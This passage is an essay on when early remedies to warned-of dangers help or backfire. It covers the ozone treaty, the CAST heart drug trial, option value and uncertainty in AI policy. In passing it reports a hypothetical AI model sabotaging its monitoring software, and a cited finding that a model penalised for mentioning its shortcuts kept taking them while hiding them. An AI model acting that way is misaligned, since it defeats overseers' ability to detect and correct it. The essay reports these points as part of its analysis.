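The treaty that saved the ozone layer began with a warning that was partly correct. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. Each chlorine atom could then destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields living things from most of the sun's ultraviolet light.

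For more than ten years, nobody could be sure how much damage CFCs would do. In 1979, a US National Academy of Sciences panel estimated that the world would eventually lose about 16% of its ozone, but by 1984 the Academy's estimate was down to 2–4%. Governments had little direct evidence that the ozone layer was already thinning. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but a 1985 international agreement committed countries only to research and cooperation.

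Two months after that agreement, British scientists reported that ozone over their Antarctic base had been falling sharply every spring. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". Some scientists blamed chlorine, while others suspected changes in the winds or the sun. When 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, research aircraft were still collecting the measurements that would soon implicate chlorine.

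The original Montreal Protocol was fairly modest. It froze production and consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels, then required a 20% cut from 1993 and a 50% cut from 1998. Poorer countries had ten more years to comply. Members also had to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join.

The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol expected to revise it. Expert panels had to review the science, the technology and the costs at least every four years, starting in 1990. If the members couldn't agree on deeper cuts to chemicals already in the treaty, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of the members' total consumption of those chemicals could impose the cuts on everyone, without each country having to ratify the change. The treaty's 50% cut would also take effect automatically unless a large majority voted to stop it.

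The members soon used these powers. In 1990 they agreed to end production of the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 richer countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. The original cuts would not have stopped chlorine from building up in the stratosphere. A 2022 scientific assessment for the United Nations projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic and 2040 over most of the world.

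The treaty almost certainly prevented enormous harm. In a 2009 simulation of a world without CFC controls, the atmospheric scientist Paul Newman and colleagues found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065. They assumed CFC use would have grown by 3% a year, which is debatable, because some governments would probably have acted later on their own. But even much slower growth would have done serious damage.

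Molina and Rowland had been right about the cause but not about where or how quickly the worst losses would appear. They had expected gradual thinning high in the stratosphere, but the ozone hole formed lower down, where chlorine reacts on the surface of icy clouds. This error did little harm because reducing CFCs would help wherever chlorine was destroying ozone.

The remedy did create a new risk, because many manufacturers switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which don't destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases too, so the treaty still reduced global warming overall. In 2016 its members agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons as well.

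The negotiators also had advantages that people facing other dangers may lack. A fairly small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and chemists could develop substitutes at a tolerable cost. One success isn't enough to determine which of these conditions mattered most, and listing failures doesn't establish what caused them.

### "It will only make things worse"

People have long claimed that reforms backfire. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman studied two centuries of arguments against the French Revolution, wider voting rights and the welfare state. He found that critics repeatedly argued that a reform would produce the opposite of what its supporters wanted, change nothing, or endanger something valuable. He called the first argument the perversity thesis.

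Hirschman accepted that reforms sometimes backfire, but thought they did so much less often than critics claimed. Predicting that a reform will backfire appeals to people partly because it is clever, since a critic can share the reformers' goal while opposing everything they propose. He also pointed out that unintended effects can be good. Compulsory schooling, for example, made it easier for many mothers to take jobs.

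An argument can be old and convenient and still be right in a particular case. Opponents of welfare and the researchers who ran the LEAP trial both claimed that a well-meant policy was causing the problem it was meant to solve, but only the LEAP researchers had randomly assigned children to test the claim. Hirschman's history is a reason to ask for such evidence, especially from people who would have opposed the policy anyway.

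He was equally critical of an argument reformers often make, that disaster is imminent and there is no time to consider the risks of acting. Both sides, he wrote, tend to look at only one set of dangers. Sencer's memo had this fault, and so would a history that recorded the deaths from vaccination in 1976 but ignored the deaths in 1957, when the vaccine came too late for most people.

### Sound warnings that AI companies might ignore

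Fear of acting wrongly can also lead people not to act. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, analyses how this could happen between two competing AI labs. Each lab has its own private system for detecting danger and must decide whether to pay for a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to its rival.

The first result is that even a compelling warning can fail to produce joint action, because each lab fears falling behind and so demands very strong evidence before it acts. The second result concerns trust. Suppose one lab finds signs that its next model would sabotage the software that monitors it, and shares only the most frightening examples. A rival lab may suspect a trick to slow its work, and will then discount later warnings from the same lab, including honest ones.

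In the model, a warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify the evidence itself. This could be a problem in practice, because a rival with a similar model of its own is best able to check the warning but also has the most to gain if the other lab slows down.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similarly bleak conclusion about the common hope that a limited AI disaster would frighten everyone into cooperating. In its model, such a disaster changes little unless it changes what the competitors stand to gain or lose, for instance by leading governments to make them liable for damage. A company that thinks its AI is safer than its rival's may even speed up to get there first.

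*Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) describes another model, in which companies that trust each other too little always race until disaster strikes. Making it easier to see what a rival is doing can make matters worse at first, because each company may wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Cooperation becomes stable only when companies can detect cheating fast enough.

These are mathematical results that depend on the modellers' assumptions about how companies think. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to pause general releases is some evidence that a lab will hold back before its rivals do, though it didn't commit the company to stop training. But the models' fear of a rival pulling ahead is real. In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause in AI development "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for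 someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI. An official who believes that has a reason to keep racing even after a convincing warning, unless China can be shown the same evidence and can prove that it has stopped too.

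## What the failures have in common, and whether it predicts them

Some warnings deserve quick action, but some remedies backfire, so people need a way to recognise a risky remedy before they use it. The eight cases suggest six questions that someone could have asked at the time. A "yes" to any of them is a reason to worry about the remedy.

1. Is the remedy untested? Proof of the danger doesn't count as a test. The British committee knew that peanut allergy could kill, but it had no trial showing that avoiding peanuts prevented it.
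2. Does it remove a protection or add a countervailing risk? Bangladesh's shallow wells contained arsenic, but they also kept families from drinking pond water.
3. Does it produce the thing feared? The answer is yes only if people set out to make the thing itself, as when a country that fears an atomic bomb builds one. Avoiding peanuts also led to allergies, but nobody could have been sure of that in 1998.
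4. Can rivals or targets respond? Saddam Hussein could hide his next nuclear project, but groundwater can't change its plans.
5. Would it be hard to stop if the reason for it disappeared? The Manhattan Project continued after its leaders learned that Germany had no bomb.
6. Will people measure only an indicator, and not the final outcome? The arsenic campaign counted unsafe wells, but for years nobody checked what switching did to child deaths.

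The table applies these questions to the eight cases, the 1976 swine flu programme and the Montreal Protocol. The answers are based on what people knew, or could have found out, when they acted. A question mark means an informed person could reasonably give the opposite answer.

| Case | Result | Untested | Removes a protection or adds a risk | Produces the thing feared | Others can respond | Hard to stop | Outcome not measured |
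|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peanut advice | Harm to high-risk infants | Yes | Yes? | No | No | No? | Yes? |
| Arsenic wells | Harm to young children, total unclear | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Atomic bomb and missile gap | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes? |
| Osirak raid | Disputed | Yes | Yes? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI companies founded for safety | Disputed | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
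| RLHF | Disputed | Yes? | Yes? | Yes? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MIRI's research agenda | Mostly wasted effort | Yes | No? | No | No | No | Yes |
| AI laws | Too early to judge | Yes | Yes? | No | Yes | Yes? | Yes |
| Swine flu programme | Small harm | No? | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Montreal Protocol | Success | Yes? | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

Counting the yes answers doesn't help predict which early actions make outcomes worse. The peanut advice, the arsenic campaign and the Montreal Protocol have three each, yet the protocol almost certainly prevented enormous harm. In the cases with six, people still disagree about whether the action did any harm.

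Nearly every early action is untested and carries some new risk, so these two features are poor predictors of failure. The 1987 ozone treaty had both. Nobody had tried to repair the ozone layer before, and some of the gases that replaced CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. Rejecting every untested remedy would have prevented the peanut advice, but also the treaty. Looking for new risks is still worthwhile because people can often reduce them once they notice them, as American regulators did with nitrites in cured meat.

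The clearest difference between the cases is whether people measured the final outcome. The members of the Montreal Protocol had measurements of the ozone layer and regular expert reviews. In 1976 doctors noticed Guillain-Barré syndrome within two months of the first swine flu injections. Measuring the outcome didn't prevent the swine flu programme from hurting people, but it can limit how long people continue with a remedy that doesn't work. The swine flu vaccinations lasted eleven weeks, while the American Academy of Pediatrics' advice to delay giving children peanuts lasted eight years.

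Being able to stop helps little without that information. Officials could have withdrawn the peanut advice or repainted the wells at any time, but they didn't know they had a reason to.

Rivals could respond in several of the disputed cases, but they could also respond in the successful one, the Montreal Protocol, whose negotiators dealt with this through trade restrictions. Rivals may also hold back if they expect others to do the same. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, illustrates this with two countries that could each rush to build superintelligent AI. Suppose the risk of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. You have a reason to rush if the rival is going to, but if it is going to hold back, rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, and winning may not be worth that. A government can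 therefore help cause a race by assuming that its rival will race.

Three of the ten remedies produced the thing people feared, and the results of all three are disputed, so we can't tell from these cases how much this feature matters. The earlier formula gives a better reason to take it seriously, because such a remedy can do more harm when the danger is greater.

### The heart drugs as a test

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) wasn't used to form these questions, so it offers a small test of them. The trial studied drugs that doctors were already prescribing to suppress extra heartbeats after a heart attack.

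The trial's result was especially clear because everyone in the comparison had already responded to treatment as doctors wanted. The investigators first gave patients one of three drugs and recorded their heartbeats. According to the *Preliminary report* (1989), a drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of 2,309 patients (75%), and only those patients were then randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo.

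By the end of March 1989, 7.7% of the patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 3.0% of those on placebo. Arrhythmic deaths and non-fatal cardiac arrests, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, were 3.6 times as common among patients taking them. Journal Watch, a digest for doctors, reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated, over an average of ten months. The investigators stopped testing these two drugs but continued with the third, moricizine. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how they changed the study to enrol patients at higher risk.

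Before the trial, a careful doctor could have answered yes to three of the six questions, because the remedy was untested, drugs that alter the heart's rhythm can also disturb it, and doctors were judging success by the extra beats instead of by deaths. The answers to the other three were no. The peanut advice and the arsenic campaign, the two cases with the best evidence of harm, follow the same pattern.

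*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a similar result from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). A small training run in effect penalised a model for writing about its shortcuts, and the model wrote about them less but didn't take fewer.

CAST is an easy test of the pattern, however, because we already know the drugs failed. Doctors also used drugs to lower blood pressure before trials had shown that this prevented strokes. Those drugs were untested, had side effects, and acted on an indicator, but they turned out to save many lives. Prasad and colleagues found that trials of established treatments confirmed almost as many as they reversed. The pattern is therefore more useful for identifying remedies that need a trial than for predicting the result.

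### Ten cases, scored in hindsight

With only one clear success among the ten cases, a feature can separate success from failure by luck. Suppose each question had two "no" answers that fell at random among the cases. The chance that both fell on the swine flu programme and the Montreal Protocol is 1 in 45 for any one question, and about 1 in 8 for at least one of the six questions. The table alone would therefore be weak evidence that measurement matters. Measurement looks important partly because there is a good explanation of how it helps.

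The scores also depend on hindsight. Avoiding peanuts gets a "yes?" for removing a protection because the LEAP trial later found that eating them was protective. The committee had mentioned tolerance in 1998, but most scientists reading its report that year would probably have answered no. The peanut advice would then have only two yes answers, the same number as MIRI's research, which mostly wasted effort.

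Anyone who already knows how a case ended will find it hard to ignore the outcome, as did the participants who judged the bypass operation. A better test would use many more remedies, including dull ones that worked. Researchers could summarise what people knew on the day of each decision, disguise the case, and ask people who didn't recognise it to answer the six questions. They could then compare the answers with what happened.

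In all five cases where the action was hard to stop, others could respond to it, so the questions about these two features may mostly measure the same thing. A rival's response gives people a new reason to continue, even if the original reason has gone. The Montreal Protocol is the only one of the ten cases in which others could respond but the participants could still change course easily. Its scheduled reviews may be the reason, but one case isn't enough to establish that.

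### What waiting is worth

An official who can't tell from the six questions whether a remedy will help or harm may do better to find out before acting. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) gave economists a way to value the chance to find out first. Suppose a landowner can clear a forest for farming now or next year, and the forest may contain a plant that yields a valuable medicine. Clearing the forest now would permanently destroy any such plant, but an owner who waits can still clear the land if the plant isn't there.

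Comparing average benefits makes clearing the land now look better than it is, because it leaves out the value of what the owner could learn by waiting. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that generations of analysts, himself included, made this mistake. He shows that waiting has this extra value only if people learn something in the meantime and can still act afterwards.

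The same reasoning applies to a remedy. Suppose the danger is real, and a remedy has a 60% chance of averting 100 units of harm and a 40% chance of adding 100. In the earlier notation, q = 0.6 and b = h = 100. The expected gain from acting now is

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20

Now suppose people can wait until they know whether the remedy helps or harms, but the delay costs 30% of the benefit. They will use it only if it helps, so waiting is worth

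0.6 × 70 = 42

Waiting loses 30% of the benefit when the remedy works, but it avoids all of the harm when the remedy doesn't, so it is worth more than twice as much as acting now.

Let d be the share of the benefit that the delay costs. If acting now has a positive expected gain, waiting is better when

d < (1 − q)h / (qb)

Here the right-hand side is 40/60, so waiting is better than acting now only if the delay removes less than two-thirds of the benefit. If acting now has a negative expected gain, waiting is better as long as the delay leaves any benefit. With h at 300, for example, acting now would lose 60 on average, while waiting would gain 42.

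People who wait rarely learn the answer for certain. If their evidence is right 80% of the time and they act only when it favours the remedy, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 70 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 100 = 25.6, only slightly better than acting now. If the evidence is right less than about 73% of the time, acting at once is better.

Delay can also have permanent effects. OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of climate change, where governments may be unable to recover money spent on reducing emissions or to reverse the warming that happens while they wait. An opportunity can disappear altogether, as Israel believed it would once Osirak was running. If delay eliminates the whole benefit, waiting is worth nothing and acting now is still worth 20. People who want to act often claim that time is running out, and since this claim can decide the matter, it deserves as much checking as the warning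 itself. The opportunity may also shrink gradually instead of closing on a particular day. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* similarly treats reversibility as a matter of degree.

### Learning from a small trial

Waiting also fails if nobody learns anything. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whatever the decision-maker did, which is a poor assumption for many remedies. If the British committee had simply delayed its peanut advice, doctors would have learned little, because so few babies were eating peanuts.

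A small trial supplies the missing information and limits the harm. Suppose a tenth of the people who might benefit receive the remedy now, and the rest wait for the result. The table compares this with the alternatives, using the same figures as before.

| Plan | Gain if the remedy helps (60%) | Gain if it harms (40%) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to everyone now | 100 | −100 | 20 |
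| Wait, learn nothing, then give it to everyone | 70 | −100 | 2 |
| Wait while the answer arrives by itself | 70 | 0 | 42 |
| Try it on a tenth, then decide for the rest | 73 | −10 | 39.8 |
| The same, but stop in time to avoid half the trial's harm | 73 | −5 | 41.8 |

The trial is worth almost as much as knowing the answer without one, and about twice as much as giving the remedy to everyone at once. It is most valuable if people can stop it partway, as the CAST investigators did. Even a trial on a tenth of the people may be larger than necessary. CAST needed about 1,500 patients to reverse a practice that affected far more, although the drugs it tested had unusually large effects.

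The arsenic campaign could have run such a trial. Testers could have asked families in randomly chosen villages to switch wells, recorded child deaths there and elsewhere for two years, and, if more children died after switching, built deep wells before extending the campaign. The trial would have been slow, and it would have been ethically difficult because some families would have kept drinking arsenic while researchers collected data. But most families without a nearby deep well had no good alternative anyway.

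Some remedies can't be tried on a small scale first. Israel couldn't test a limited strike on Iraq's reactor to see how Saddam would react. Roosevelt could approve research on an atomic bomb before approving production, but the research taught him more about the physics than about what Germany was doing. Small trials also reveal little about how rivals will respond. If OpenAI had tested ChatGPT privately on a few thousand people, it would have learned whether they liked it, but not how much faster Google would move once the product was public. Laws can be partly tested this way. One state's AI law can serve as a trial for the others if someone measures whether it reduces harm, not just whether companies comply.

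### Whether anyone can know the sign

Waiting and trials help only if people can eventually find out whether a remedy does good or harm. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, doubts that anyone can be confident of this for work on AI. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, Robert Wiblin suggests that some projects, such as improving security, are about 60% likely to look beneficial in a few decades, if they matter at all. Karnofsky finds that more reasonable for goals of limited scope, but he puts the chance of helping only slightly above 50% for people trying to improve humanity's long-run future.

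Karnofsky's reason is that AI is "too multidimensional". He worries about AI systems taking over the world, but also about the wrong people using AI to do so, and measures against one can make the other more likely. Restricting advanced AI to a few closely regulated projects might make it easier to keep the systems under control, but it would also give the people running those projects much more power. He adds that a safety researcher could do harm just by annoying an important person.

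When acting is only slightly more likely to help than harm, more information is very valuable, if people can get it. If the possible benefit and harm are equal in size and the chance of helping is 51%, acting now has an expected gain of only 2% of that size. Waiting for a clear answer would be better unless the delay reduced the benefit by more than 96%.

*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) makes the stronger claim that people trying to do the most good for everyone can't justify even a figure like 51%. DiGiovanni argues that to prefer one action on these grounds, you need a reason to think that someone who could add up all its consequences would prefer it too. You have no such reason if your understanding of those consequences is too vague. The paper also argues that people's understanding of how their actions will affect the whole future is that vague, partly because they keep discovering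 considerations that reverse earlier conclusions.

Suppose the chance that a project helps could reasonably be anywhere from 40% to 60%. If b and h are both 100, its expected gain could be anywhere from −20 to 20. DiGiovanni would say that choosing any single number in that range, including zero, is arbitrary. One reply is that unknown benefits and harms should cancel out. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing which are larger is no reason to treat them as equal, and that after learning of even one new consideration, we could no longer say they cancel out.

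The argument depends heavily on the claim that such reversals are common. *What's the clearest example of a complex cluelessness sign flip* asks for a case in which people were confident that an action was good, learned something, and became confident that it was bad. It treats early efforts to publicise the dangers of AI as a doubtful example, because most people involved were probably unsure from the start. The heart drugs come closer, since many doctors had been prescribing them. But a randomised trial, CAST, revealed the harm, which is also evidence that people can learn the direction of an effect when they measure the right thing.

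Some critics object that doing nothing is also a choice. Carlsmith makes this point about restraining AI development. He says restraint could do more harm than good by concentrating power, giving ground to authoritarian governments, provoking a backlash, or letting progress build up during a pause and arrive all at once afterwards. But in any scenario where humanity can survive only by slowing down, he argues, people who reject restraint are in effect saying that "our plan is to die". He therefore wants governments to build the ability to slow AI development, even if they don't use it yet.

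DiGiovanni answers that having to choose doesn't give anyone a reason to choose one option over another. That is correct, but it applies equally to leaving things alone. If nobody can know whether a safety law will improve the far future, nobody can know whether rejecting the law will either. Someone who uses this uncertainty only to argue against new proposals is treating the present course as safe, and in AI that course includes companies training more powerful models every few months.

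DiGiovanni's argument is strongest for consequences over billions of years, and much weaker for a limited question such as whether more children will die if their families change wells. DiGiovanni accepts that people can make everyday decisions, because they understand the causes better and have a record of success. Many questions about AI policy fall between these extremes. Researchers could probably find out within ten years whether reporting rules reduce serious accidents, but not whether the rules improve the next million years.

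Karnofsky suggests that people who want a more reliable benefit on a smaller scale consider farm animal welfare or global poverty. The arsenic campaign was that kind of project, with a visible danger and a cheap remedy, and it still probably killed children. But researchers could count the deaths, and they had evidence of the harm within about ten years of the first wells being painted.
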